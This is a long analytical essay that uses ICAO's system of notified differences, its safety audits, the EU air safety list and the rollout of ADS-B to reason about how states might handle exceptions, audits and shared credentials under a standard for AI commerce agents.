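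By ICAO's count, 188 states, nearly all of them, had notified differences through EFOD at least once by 2024. But only 43 percent used it between 2022 and 2024, according to a passage on airworthiness in the audit report. ICAO amends its annexes often, so many of the older entries are probably out of date.

A state can declare many differences and still be safe. Australia declares a category C difference because its aviation legislation does not define the word "likely". In its list for the annex on weather services, Airservices Australia (2025) labels many paragraphs "less protective or partially implemented" because the rule isn't in Australian regulations, while noting that national practice complies. The list uses the same label where practice does fall short. In the other direction, NAV Portugal's *GEN 1.7 Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices And Procedures* declares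 Portugal's legal definition of the candela, a unit of light intensity, to be stricter than ICAO's.

Ranking states by the number of differences they file would therefore place states that file nothing above those whose lawyers report carefully. An exception to a standard for AI agents should record separately whether the state's law contains the requirement, whether practice meets it, and what a foreign seller can no longer rely on.

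### How quickly exceptions add up

Suppose a standard for agents has ten requirements, and each state has an independent 10 percent chance of taking an exception to each one. Kenya and Portugal match fully only if neither takes an exception. There are 20 possible exceptions between them, so the chance of a full match is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. With three requirements, it is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. ICAO's 193 members form 18,528 possible pairs, of which about 2,250 would match on all ten requirements and about 9,850 would match on three.

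If a purchase involved a third state, for instance because the agent's deployer was Irish, the chance that all three states matched on ten requirements would fall to about 4 percent. The 10 percent rate is only an illustration. Some mismatches, such as different periods for keeping purchase records, also don't stop a sale.

The result also depends on whether states' exceptions are stricter than the standard. Say the standard requires agents to ask their users before spending more than 80 euros, and Kenya sets the limit at 20. An agent that follows the Kenyan rule also meets the standard when it shops in Lisbon. Suppose half of all exceptions are stricter, and an agent can do business wherever its home rule is at least as strict as the local one. An agent from one state would then have about a 38 percent chance of meeting all ten requirements in another.

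A company can raise that figure by programming its agents to follow the stricter local rule when they shop abroad, but it cannot make up for a registry that its government doesn't run. Some requirements, such as the format of a credential, also differ without one version being stricter than another.

Exceptions are also unlikely to be independent. If the same tenth of states took every exception, the other nine-tenths would all match one another, and 81 percent of pairs would match fully instead of 12 percent. But the states in that tenth would match no state outside their own group, and they would probably be the ones with the fewest staff and the least money.

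Clustering is more helpful when it follows regional blocs, because states with the same exceptions can still work together. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2020) sought a single EU position on differences from many ICAO annexes. Portugal's published list of differences quotes the EU's shared rules of the air. Two EU members may both depart from an ICAO Standard and still have identical rules. Similarly, Australia and New Zealand both depart from the Standard on pilots' ages, and their rules are nearly identical.

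Exceptions might instead concentrate on a few expensive requirements. Suppose half of all states took an exception to the first requirement, half to the second, and none to the other eight. The average would still be one exception per state, but if the choices were independent, only 6 percent of pairs would match fully. Concentrated exceptions would be easier to fix than evenly spread ones, since every pair would match on the other eight requirements and negotiators would know which two to leave out of the core.

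The calculation supports a small core of requirements that allow no exceptions. If three of the ten requirements were in that core, every pair of states would match on those three, and about 23 percent of pairs would match on all ten. But negotiators should not choose the core by importance alone, because banning exceptions does not give a small ministry the staff to run a registry around the clock. A common credential format and a way to revoke stolen credentials are better candidates, especially if neighboring states can share the revocation service.

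### Exceptions in trade law

Article 2.4 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets governments depart from a relevant international standard in their technical regulations only if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. A WTO member may have to defend its reason in a dispute with another member, whereas an ICAO member can depart from a Standard whenever it thinks this is necessary.

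Article 12.4 recognizes that developing countries should not be expected to use international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. This is closer to the capacity-first approach than anything in Article 38, which offers every state the same exception, whether it is the United States or Tuvalu.

Trade law also requires earlier notice than ICAO does. If a government plans a regulation that departs from an international standard and may significantly affect trade, Article 2.9 requires it to notify other members while it can still change the text. Under ICAO's regime, states mainly report differences after the Council has adopted a Standard. Early notice of a foreign registration rule for agents would give a developer in Nairobi time to object or prepare.

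But a ticket seller would learn from Article 12.4 only that Kenya might reasonably do less than the standard requires, not whether Kenya verifies the companies behind its agents. An agent standard could combine the two regimes. States would be free to depart from anything outside the core, as at ICAO, but each would have to list the requirements it does not meet. Poorer states would not have to justify departures caused by a lack of money, while a large economy that demanded its own credential format would have to give a reason that others could challenge.

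### What would settle the question for agents

Nobody yet knows how many exceptions states would take from an agent standard, or which ones. A group of perhaps twenty states, some with few technical staff, could find out by declaring their positions on a short list of requirements and then letting their agents trade. Researchers should count failed and refused purchases as well as pairs of states whose positions don't match, because a mismatch between two large markets matters far more than one between countries that hardly trade.

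The trial would also have to test whether states that declare no exceptions meet the standard. Researchers could query each registry from abroad, at night and on public holidays, and present it with credentials it had already revoked. If states that declared no exceptions failed these tests about as often as the others, sellers would have no reason to take the lack of a declared exception as a sign of compliance.

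It is even less certain that sellers would use machine-readable exceptions. EFOD stores differences in a database, and Australia generates some of its public files from it, but those files are still documents for people to read. A2A's agent cards show that software can act on a declared technical limitation. A lack of government supervision is harder to handle because the seller has to decide how much risk to accept.

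An experiment could give some sellers a data feed of exceptions and others only a published list. Researchers could check logs to see whether the sellers' software read the feed and acted on it, such as by holding a ticket until morning because Kenya's registry was closed. They could then compare the two groups' fraud losses and the number of honest customers each group turned away.

Machine-readable exceptions might also backfire. A cautious seller would find it easiest to block every agent from any country that had declared an exception. Countries that declared their exceptions honestly would then lose sales, and their governments would soon stop declaring them. The trial should therefore run long enough to show whether states keep declaring exceptions once they see how sellers respond.

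## Do audits raise compliance, or does the threat of lost market access?

Sellers can rely on a state's declarations only if someone other than that state checks them. In aviation, ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999 and publishes their scores. The United States or the European Union may also restrict airlines from countries with poor oversight. Average scores have risen, but it is hard to tell how much the audits and the restrictions each contributed. The choice would be similar for agent standards. Governments could pay for auditors and training, or sellers could refuse agents from countries that fail audits, though refusal would hurt poor states most.

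### Two explanations for broken commitments

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom break treaties on purpose and that noncompliance more often has one of three other causes. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so governments can disagree in good faith about what they promised. Some states lack the capacity to do what they promised. And the social and economic changes that a treaty calls for take time, so a state that is making progress can look like it is cheating.

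If this is right, punishment does little good, because losing a trade route does not give a ministry inspectors. Chayes and Chayes add that sanctions are costly, hard to organize and may not work, so states rarely use them. Chayes and Chayes would settle for an "acceptable" level of compliance, given what the treaty is meant to protect. They start by assuming that states generally tend to comply, which they admit no data can prove.

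Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called this the managerial school and disputed its conclusions. They agreed that states comply with most treaties, but pointed out that states mostly choose to sign treaties that require little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, possibly because it has switched to easier music and not because rehearsals are useless.

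Downs and his co-authors measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. A state gains more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so a heavier punishment is needed to deter it. In their model, two states would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 percent.

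Their example of oil tankers is closer to the threat of lost market access. Early limits on oil discharges at sea had little success. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Almost every owner installed the tanks, although they were expensive and reduced cargo space. The new rule was also easier to check, since an inspector in port can see a tank but not what a ship discharged in mid-ocean the week before. So the case supports a credible penalty, but also the openness that the managerial school recommends.

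ICAO's Standards require little change from the United States, which would license pilots and inspect airlines without any treaty. They require much more from a country that has to set up an inspectorate for a handful of aircraft. If such countries fall short mainly because they lack money and training, their oversight should improve once they get them, whether or not anyone threatens them. If they mainly lack motive, we would expect them to do the cheap parts of the job first and leave the expensive or unpopular parts until they face a penalty.

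### How ICAO audits a government

ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), which audits states, not airlines, began in 1999 after accidents increased in the late 1980s and the 1990s. The first audits covered only ICAO's annexes on personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005 the program added accident investigation, air navigation services and airports. ICAO then audited each state once every six years, an approach it later called a "snapshot", according to Werfelman's *Monitoring Safety* (2012). Since January 2013, ICAO has instead monitored states continuously through an online system. It decides which states to visit based on their earlier results, air traffic and progress in correcting known problems.

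Auditors work from a standard list of questions. The edition ICAO used from 2022 to 2024 had 790. Each question belongs to one of eight audit areas: legislation, organization, licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and airports. It also belongs to one of eight "critical elements", the parts of a working oversight system. In licensing, for example, auditors might look for a legal power to suspend licenses under the first element, trained examiners under the fourth, and action against a flying school that faked its exams under the eighth.

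If auditors cannot find enough evidence that the state complies, they issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". ICAO changes the mark only after the state has corrected every deficiency in the finding and ICAO has verified the corrections. It can usually verify a new law or procedure from documents at its headquarters, but it generally has to send a team to confirm that inspectors are doing their job.

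The main result is a percentage called effective implementation (EI):

EI = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

A state with 480 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions has an EI of 68.6 percent. If it later satisfies ICAO on another 35, its score rises to 73.6 percent. The calculation excludes questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft manufacturing in a country that makes no aircraft.

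Because every question counts equally, a state can gain as much by keeping better training records as by proving that it grounds unsafe aircraft. ICAO therefore also calculates two narrower scores, one for priority questions, which cover matters that significantly affect flight safety, and one for the last three elements, which concern what regulators do in practice. ICAO also recalculates scores whenever it revises the questions, so a state's EI can change even if nothing in the country has.

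### Rules and staff improved more than enforcement

Between 2014 and 2024, average EI rose from 62.47 to 68.67 percent across the 159 states with results under continuous monitoring. The table shows how ICAO's averages changed for each element.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | A law that lets regulators inspect and enforce | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
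| 2. Operating regulations | Detailed rules in line with the annexes | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| 3. State system | An authority with clear functions and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Trained inspectors and other specialists | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before anyone may fly or operate | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
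| 7. Surveillance | Regular inspections afterwards | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Action when inspectors find a problem | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

The first five elements gained an average of 9.6 points, while the last three gained an average of only 3.7. Aviation law gained little, but it already had the highest score in 2014.

The gap is widest in Western and Central Africa. The region's score for operating regulations rose from 55.3 to 77.8 percent, slightly above the 77.2 percent of ICAO's European and North Atlantic region. Its score for resolving safety issues rose only from 28.5 to 35.7 percent, while the European and North Atlantic score went from 69.3 to 70.5. The two regions now have written rules of similar quality, but the African regulators score about half as well at acting on the problems they find. In North America, Central America and the Caribbean,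 the score for resolving safety issues fell from 64.0 to 56.6 percent.

Supporters of enforcement would expect this pattern, because a government can easily satisfy auditors by copying regulations, whereas grounding the national airline makes powerful enemies. But a lack of resources could also explain it. A regulator must hire and train inspectors to find problems before it can resolve them. According to ICAO, 63 percent of states have too few staff to regulate airports, and almost 60 percent have no working process for dealing with airports that leave problems uncorrected.

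Future scores should help distinguish the two explanations. If a shortage of qualified staff was the bottleneck, the large gain in staff should lead to more inspections and then to more corrected problems. If the staff score keeps rising over the next ten years but the score for resolving safety issues stays below 60 percent, lack of means will be a much weaker explanation.

Some of the improvement may be superficial. ICAO finds that regulators of air navigation services often write their technical guidance to mirror the audit questions. Such guidance tends not to explain what inspectors should check or how, so it can help a state pass an audit without improving its inspections.

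Scores also often fall from one audit to the next. ICAO compared consecutive audits of the same states and found that 50 scores rose, by an average of 20.76 points, while 39 (44 percent) fell, by an average of 15.34. ICAO takes the overall average gain of 4.94 points as a sign that the program works. A fall of 15 points means losing about 105 satisfactory answers out of 700. In a small authority, the departure of a few experienced inspectors might cause a drop that large, though a stricter audit team or new questions could also explain part of it.

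### Whether the audits caused the improvement

To show the program's effect on safety, ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection. The projection takes the lowest accident rate of any year from 1975 to 1999 and applies it to each year's traffic up to 2024. Actual accidents fell while projected accidents rose with traffic.

The comparison has no control group of similar states that ICAO did not audit. It assumes that without the audits, flying would never have become safer than in the best year before 1999. Better aircraft and cockpit warning systems would probably have reduced accidents anyway, and ICAO itself attributes part of the improvement to technology.

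The timing of audits also distorts the scores. A state can ask for a visit, and ICAO considers the progress the state has documented, so some visits come just when a state is ready to pass. States that expect a bad result have a reason to delay the visit. ICAO agreed to ten postponements from 2022 to 2024 and says requests for them have increased significantly. States that ICAO visits because of a very poor score may also do better next time partly by chance, since an unusually bad result is often followed by a more ordinary one.

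ICAO has never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen, and it has audited Afghanistan and Iraq only from documents. The ten-year comparison leaves out 34 of ICAO's 193 members. If the missing states have weaker oversight than the rest, as seems likely for those at war, the published average is too high.

The link between EI and accidents is uncertain too. ICAO reports a correlation, but independent tests of it seem to be scarce, perhaps because accidents are so rare. *Aviation Safety Needs Renewed Focus* (Airline Ratings, 2025) gives ICAO's count of accidents on scheduled commercial flights as 95 in 2024 (2.56 per million departures) and 66 in 2023 (1.87 per million). At the 2024 rate, a country with 50,000 departures a year would have about one accident every eight years. Researchers would have to wait decades to learn from that country's accidents whether an audit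 had helped.

Combining countries into regions would help only a little. Werfelman reports that Africa had 16.8 accidents per million departures in 2010, five times Europe's 3.3, but Africa's rate was based on just 17 accidents, so a few more or fewer would have changed it considerably. Regions also differ in many ways other than oversight.

Accident records are also least complete where oversight is weak. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites an ICAO Assembly paper on 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023, only 57 percent of which had a published final report. The Assembly paper attributes the gap to a lack of capacity and uneven compliance with ICAO's investigation rules. Accident investigation also has the lowest average EI of any audit area, at 56.1 percent. A study that relied on published reports would miss many accidents in states with low scores and could underestimate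 the harm of weak oversight.

### How weak oversight costs a country its routes

ICAO's strongest warning is a Significant Safety Concern, which it issues when a state provides too little oversight to ensure that ICAO's standards are applied. ICAO stresses that this does not necessarily mean a particular airline or airport is unsafe. ICAO cannot ban an airline, but it sends its detailed findings to every member state, and each can take whatever action it considers necessary. The state concerned has to report its progress regularly. If a state keeps postponing its audit, ICAO can demand information and then, if appropriate, issue a Significant Safety Concern.

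The penalties therefore come from other governments. The FAA has rated other countries' oversight since 1992, seven years before ICAO's program began. A Category 2 rating, like the one the six Eastern Caribbean states received in 2020, blocks only new routes to the United States. This does a country's airlines little harm at first, but more as competitors open new routes.

The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. A listed airline cannot fly to, from or over the EU, and the list can include airlines that do not serve Europe, to warn travelers (Delpero, 2026, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?*). The June 2026 update brought the total to 154 airlines.

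Most of these bans punish airlines for their government's failings. The European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024) attributes the listing of 100 of the 129 airlines then on the list to inadequate supervision by the authorities of 15 countries. A careful airline in one of those countries loses access to Europe along with careless ones. It therefore has a reason to press its government for reform, but it cannot hire the government's inspectors itself.

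A listed airline can also lose passengers outside Europe. According to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8 percent of Europeans in a survey would still book a flight with a listed airline. But only 12 percent check the list before they fly, so many would probably board without knowing the airline is listed.

All this makes the effect of audits harder to isolate. ICAO's audit program has always run alongside American ratings, and for most of its existence alongside the EU list as well. A government that prepares carefully for an ICAO audit may want a better score, continued access to European routes, or both.

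### Nepal and Kyrgyzstan

The recent history of two countries helps to separate the effect of audits from the threat of lost market access. ICAO audited Nepal in 2013 and issued a Significant Safety Concern about aircraft operations. That December, the EU banned all airlines certified by Nepal, according to Everest Chronicle's *EU backs Nepal's aviation safety reforms as blacklist review looms*. Nepal then worked with ICAO on an assistance project, and they resolved the concern in July 2017 (ICAO, 2017). For most of those four years, Nepal had the auditors' findings, outside help and a European ban at the same time, so its success could support either explanation.

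ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the EU ban remained. The following year, FlightGlobal reported, the European Commission acknowledged "some limited progress" but found Nepal's information insufficient to lift the ban. The EU mainly wants Nepal to split its Civil Aviation Authority, which inspects its own work because it both regulates aviation and provides services such as running airports.

Nepal has still not done this. Sangam Prasain's *15 ministers, 15 years later, Nepal’s aviation overhaul remains grounded* (The Kathmandu Post, 2026) describes how governments drafted, withdrew and reintroduced bills over the terms of fifteen tourism ministers. In the Asia News Network version, industry insiders allege that officials, employee groups and politicians resist the change because the present structure gives them power and control over large sums of money.

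The government promised to complete the split by mid-January 2027. *Nepal's EU air safety delisting plan at risk as aviation bills stall* (The Kathmandu Post, 2026) reports that two bills reached the lower house only hours before its session ended on 2 October. Nepal was still on the list on 4 December. In *Nepal steps up diplomatic, legal efforts to exit EU flight ban* (Peoples' Review, 2026), the tourism minister, Khadkaraj Paudel, says the ban harms tourism and has raised insurance costs for visitors. Nepal has sent the EU a corrective plan after an on-site assessment, and Paudel presented it in Brussels on 11 November. He also said there had been no engagement with the EU in the past three years until the present government resumed it.

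Nepal's case fits neither theory well. Splitting an authority takes legal work and some money, but fifteen years of unfinished bills suggest that a lack of means is not the main obstacle. Downs and his co-authors warned that technical assistance cannot remove this kind of domestic political problem, but thirteen years of lost routes have not removed it either. In their account, a punishment works only if the offender loses more from it than it gains by breaking the rule. In Nepal, the airlines and the tourist trade bear most of the loss, while the people who allegedly block reform would lose power if it went ahead.

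The EU's ban also depends little on ICAO's score. Nepal scored 70.1 percent in its 2022 audit, about three points more than before, according to Khabarhub's *Nepal sees improvement in air safety rating*. This was above the 2024 world average, but the EU kept the ban because it wanted one specific reform. Nepal's overall score rose even though its score for legislation fell from 90.48 to 76.19 percent, according to provisional results obtained by The Kathmandu Post (2022).

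Kyrgyzstan is better evidence that enforcement raises compliance. The EU banned all of its airlines when it created the list in 2006 and lifted the ban in June 2026. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that shortly before the ban was lifted, the Kyrgyz regulator suspended the operating certificates of five airlines and left seven active, "as part of its drive to get the EU ban lifted". Suspending certificates is the kind of unpopular step that states are slowest to take. It also left the regulator with fewer airlines to supervise, so the same inspectors can give each one more attention.

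The ban still lasted twenty years, and the Commission credited the country with strengthening its oversight throughout. The Times of Central Asia's *EU Air Safety List* notes that even with the ban lifted, each airline will need suitable aircraft before regular flights to Europe can begin.

The Kyrgyz regulator could suspend certificates itself, whereas Nepal's reform has to pass parliament. The Eastern Caribbean's recovery also stalled over legislation. Losing routes may push regulators to use powers they already have, but seems much less effective at getting legislators to grant new ones. The pattern is worth testing, but three cases are too few to establish a rule.

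The EU relies on both theories. The Kathmandu Post's *EU expands aviation safety partnership with Nepal* (2026) reports that the EU expanded its safety partnership with Nepal in June 2026, while the ban was in force. *The European Union and its Member States continue to foster joint cooperation*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes how Nepal can get off the list, with a technical meeting in Brussels, a visit by European experts and then removal. The visit is meant to check whether Nepal has put its improvements into practice, so a new law will not be enough.

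### Who could shut out a country's agents

Governments of large markets could restrict agents the way the EU restricts airlines. The EU, for example, could require sellers to refuse credentials from any registry that failed an audit. This would matter to companies around the world, because few can do without European customers. But the EU, the United States and China might each demand different reforms, and a small registry would then have to satisfy all three.

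Platforms could restrict access without a government. The proxies that filter traffic for many websites could treat every agent from a country's registry as untrusted within minutes of discovering a problem, which is useful when someone has stolen a signing key. But a developer in Nairobi might never learn why their agent stopped working or whom to ask for a review, whereas Nepal at least knows what the EU wants and where to send its corrective plan.

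Payment networks have perhaps the most effective lever because they can stop an agent from buying a ticket, much as ports could detain tankers. Refusing a payment takes effect at once, costs the network little and can lose the agent's owner a sale. It also undermines one of Chayes and Chayes's arguments, that sanctions are too expensive and difficult to organize for regular use. Sanctions against agents might be so cheap that companies would use them too often.

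Even sanctions that are easy to impose would have the same problem as in Nepal, where those who bear the losses cannot fix the fault. If a payment network blocked all Kenyan agents because the registry was unresponsive at night, developers would lose their income while the ministry kept its budget. The developers could lobby the ministry, but a young industry with few companies has little political influence. Kenya also could not credibly threaten to retaliate, because few foreign companies depend on its market.

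Milder penalties would reduce the damage. Like the FAA, a payment network could keep accepting a country's existing agents but refuse new ones. It could also set a low spending limit for agents whose registry it could not reach, and raise the limit automatically once the connection was restored. The penalty would then match the risk from the failure. An airline ban cannot be adjusted this finely because regulators can only allow or forbid a flight.

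Downs and his co-authors also mention a strategy of admitting only states that will rarely need to break the rules, so that a small group could adopt demanding standards and enforce them strictly. They are unsure whether states must choose between deep cooperation and wide membership. A club like this for agent standards would probably exclude the states with the weakest registries, whose developers most need foreign sellers to trust them.

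### How to measure the effect of each

ICAO could measure the effect of its audits by choosing at random which of several similar states to visit first. States already have to wait their turn, since ICAO carried out 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024 and would need about 16 years at that pace to audit all 193 members once. Researchers could compare the states visited early with those still waiting, using both EI and inspections of their aircraft at foreign airports.

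Large swings in the scores would make small effects hard to detect. If every rising score had gone up by exactly 20.76 points and every falling score had gone down by exactly 15.34, the changes between audits would have a standard deviation of about 18 points, and the true spread must be larger. With that much variation, a study would need about 200 states in each group, more than exist in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point effect at the usual level of significance. Detecting a ten-point effect would take about 50 states in each group, which is possible but would require several years of audits.

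Agent registries would be much easier to study. Researchers could repeat the test with revoked credentials from abroad every night for a year, without a team of inspectors having to travel. They could then assign registries by lottery to four groups:

- regular tests with published results;
- the same tests, plus money and engineers to fix the problems they reveal;
- the same tests, plus a warning that sellers will limit purchases by the registry's agents if it has not improved by a set date;
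- the tests, the help and the warning together.

If help alone worked as well as help with a warning, sellers would have little reason to threaten poor states, but donors would need to question whether their funding was useful if registries improved only after a warning. A trial with twenty states would have only five in each group, so it could detect only large differences. Researchers could learn more from each state by starting with tests alone and introducing the help and the warning later, at randomly chosen dates.

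Audits should measure fraud as well as compliance. Chayes and Chayes recall that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. Similarly, if a standard gave registries an hour to revoke stolen credentials, every registry might comply while thieves spent the money within ten minutes.

The trial would also have to include registries that are likely to fail. Those that expect to pass would be the first to volunteer, and researchers would learn little from them about the rest. To attract states with weak registries, organizers could cover their costs and let them withdraw from the purchase limits if honest developers began to lose too much business.

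## Can states with unequal infrastructure share one identification signal?

Even a registry that passes every audit is of little use to a seller abroad whose software cannot read its identifiers. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem through ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their identity and satellite-derived position. Airliners from rich and poor countries send the same kind of signal, and a state can receive it with much cheaper equipment than radar. But states have found it harder to acquire the skills to rely on the signal than to share it, and some that installed receivers years ago still do not let controllers use them to keep aircraft apart.

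### From satellite fix to controller's screen

The aircraft gets its position from GPS or a similar satellite system and broadcasts it, with its altitude and speed, through its transponder, the radio that also responds to radar signals. Any ground station in line of sight can pick up the message and pass it to a control center, where software determines whether to show it to the controller.

ICAO's *Report of SURICG11*, which records a March 2026 meeting on surveillance in Asia and the Pacific, includes sample values for such a message. Flight TLM912, with aircraft address 883031, is at 18.67 degrees north and 103.18 degrees east, traveling at 498 knots at 31,000 feet.

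The address is a 24-bit number, usually written as six hexadecimal characters. ICAO divides the roughly 16.8 million addresses into blocks, from 1,024 for the smallest states to more than a million for the largest. Each state assigns addresses from its block to the aircraft on its register. The address 883031 is in Thailand's block and the coordinates are in Laos, so a control center in Laos can tell that the aircraft is registered in Thailand without contacting Thailand. Two states that keep to their own blocks cannot accidentally issue the same address, and a state with twenty aircraft could manage its block with a spreadsheet.

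However, a technician can enter the address incorrectly or forget to change it when an airline sells the aircraft abroad. ICAO's *Report of the Tenth Meeting of the Surveillance Implementation Coordination Group* (2025) mentions a 2024 regional guideline on broadcasts whose address or flight number does not match the flight plan.

Each message also contains indicators of how far to trust the reported position. ICAO's *ADS-B Implementation and Operations Guidance Document* (2022) defines three important ones. NACp gives the margin of error that the position stays within 95 percent of the time. NIC gives a wider "containment radius" around the reported position, and SIL gives the probability that the aircraft is outside that radius without any warning. The United States requires position accuracy better than 0.05 nautical miles (about 93 meters), according to the aviation services company AerSale.

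Sometimes the indicators contradict each other. New Zealand told the March 2026 meeting about a type of transponder that sent zeros for accuracy and containment but the highest value for SIL. New Zealand's controllers see a warning on such reports and may not use them to separate aircraft.

### One link for the world, and a second for American light aircraft

Engineers developed three radio links that could carry these messages. 1090 MHz Extended Squitter adds ADS-B data to the transmissions of a transponder that most airliners already carried. The Universal Access Transceiver (UAT), an American design on 978 MHz, also has the capacity to send pilots weather and traffic information. VDL Mode 4, a Swedish design, uses the aviation VHF band and gives each aircraft short time slots in which to transmit.

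In 2003 an ICAO conference recommended that states introduce ADS-B early and keep it harmonized and interoperable. International aviation settled on 1090 MHz, largely because airlines could upgrade a transponder they already had. A competing standard, VDL Mode 4, would have required a new radio on every airliner.

The United States kept UAT for aircraft that fly low. Its rules require 1090 MHz in Class A airspace, which begins at 18,000 feet, but allow either link elsewhere, as FLYING's *FAA Releases Advisory Circular Covering ADS-B Ops* explains. UAT also gives some private pilots more privacy, because they can use a temporary address when they haven't filed a flight plan and aren't using air traffic control services.

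Aircraft on different links cannot receive each other's signals directly, so American ground stations rebroadcast each link's messages on the other. This works because the United States has a dense network of stations. Canada requires 1090 MHz in Class A and B airspace, so a UAT-only aircraft does not comply there. China used five UAT stations for flight training but had converted them to 1090 MHz by 2022. A second format seems workable for a large, rich country that pays for the rebroadcasting, but it would be a poor choice for a small one.

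### New versions of the same standard

Agreement on a link still left open what the messages should contain. The American standards body RTCA published its specification for 1090 MHz equipment, DO-260, in 2000, followed by DO-260A in 2003 and DO-260B in 2009. The original expressed the quality of a position as a single number, which later versions split into separate indicators for accuracy, containment and probability. If a state sets a minimum for each indicator, its software cannot fully check an older transponder, because the older messages do not contain all the values.

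Early adopters were the most exposed to changes in the standard. Australia accepted the older versions, but the FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance—Broadcast (ADS–B) Out Performance Requirements* (2010) set stricter standards only months after DO-260B appeared. An aircraft that met Australia's rules could therefore fail the American ones. The American rule also covers foreign aircraft, as AIN's *FAA* (2018) reported, so an airline from a poor country has to pay for the upgrade to fly there.

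Canada also requires aircraft to transmit upward as well as toward the ground, because it relies partly on receivers in space. AVweb's *Canada Phasing In Space-Based ADS-B Starting In 2023* reports that many American light aircraft have only a belly antenna, which is enough in the United States but not in Canada. NAV CANADA, the private nonprofit company that runs the country's air traffic control, may filter out older versions of ADS-B equipment even when a receiver picks them up. Its *ADS-B Below FL290 FAQ* (2022) tells pilots that their aircraft may be missing from controllers' screens because it has an older version or no working top antenna.

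Ground equipment goes out of date as well. Two of the five stations in Laos were built for DO-260A. ICAO has warned that stations may misread DO-260B messages during an upgrade.

Regulators can at least avoid making owners of newer equipment wait for a rule change. Canada's rule accepts DO-260B "or newer", whereas the United States had to amend its regulations in 2023 to accept later standards (FAA, 2023).

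### Deadlines, exemptions and who paid

The table compares mandates in four rich jurisdictions with the situation in three lower-income states. The Canadian dates come from Wings' *Updated timeline for ADS-B mandate in Canada* and NAV CANADA. The European dates come from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), and most of the Asian information comes from ICAO's regional meetings.

| Place | Airspace or aircraft covered | Deadline | Delays and exemptions |
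|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Flights at or above 29,000 feet, then all instrument flights | December 2013, then February 2017 | Some private flights had until 2020 |
| United States | Classes A, B and C and some other airspace | January 2020 | No general delay; some older GPS receivers allowed until the end of 2024 |
| Europe | Aircraft over 5,700 kg or faster than 250 knots | December 2020 | Until June 2023 with a retrofit plan; aircraft from before June 1995 exempt |
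| Canada | Class A, then Class B | August 2023, then May 2024 | First planned for 2021; lower airspace not before 2028 |
| Bhutan | Not yet settled | Target of 2029 | Seven stations on trial |
| Laos | Undecided in August 2024 | None | Stations used only for monitoring |
| Nepal | None yet | None | Stations in test operation since 2021 |

The United States kept its 2020 deadline partly because it gave owners almost ten years' notice and built the ground network early. When the FAA issued the rule in 2010, it expected to finish the ground stations in 2013, according to AIN's *FAA Mandates Aircraft ADS-B ‘Out’ Equipage by 2020* (2010). Owners who wanted to fly without ADS-B had to request permission before each flight. AEA's *FAA makes clear statement on non-compliant aircraft* reports that the FAA would presume a violation if they did not.

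Canada tried to move faster, but in October 2019 its transport ministry told NAV CANADA to keep accommodating unequipped aircraft until a proper regulation was in force, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Skies reported that NAV CANADA then planned to give suitably equipped aircraft priority from 2021 instead of excluding the rest. It later set a deadline of February 2023 but postponed it because of equipment shortages during the pandemic.

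Figures for equipage, the share of aircraft with the required equipment, seldom date from the deadline itself. In the year before the Canadian mandate, NAV CANADA estimated equipage at about 95 percent in Class A airspace but only 65 percent in Class B, the lower airspace, which has more light aircraft and was given a later deadline (Aviation Today, 2022). A year before Europe's 2020 deadline, nearly a thousand aircraft were at risk of missing it, according to Aviation Today's *European Operators, Regulators Working on New ADS-B Implementation Plan*. Laos estimated that 90 percent of aircraft in its airspace had the type of transponder that ADS-B builds on, but some of those may not have broadcast their position.

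Aircraft owners paid for most of the onboard equipment, with some public funding. The FAA offered $500 rebates for light aircraft, and Australia later introduced a rebate too. OPSGROUP's *ADS-B Mandates in 2023* notes that the EU funded some retrofits, but owners who took the money could not use the deadline extension to June 2023. The regional airlines' association ERA (2019) objected that upgrading aircraft close to retirement was disproportionately expensive. The final European rules exempted aircraft that would leave service in Europe by October 2025, according to EASA (2020).

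In all four rich jurisdictions, the date depended mainly on how quickly owners could fit equipment, while in Laos and Nepal the obstacle has been ground infrastructure.

### Stations that controllers cannot use

Nepal installed four ADS-B stations in 2020, partly to cover a stretch of the air route to Delhi beyond the range of its radars. ICAO's procedures allow states to use such stations for air traffic control only if the quality of the reports exceeds values that each state's own authority specifies. According to ICAO's *Challenges Faced by Nepal in Implementing ADS-B Based Surveillance* (2023), Nepal could not use its stations this way because it had found no technical guidance on which values to choose, and the manuals for its display system did not help.

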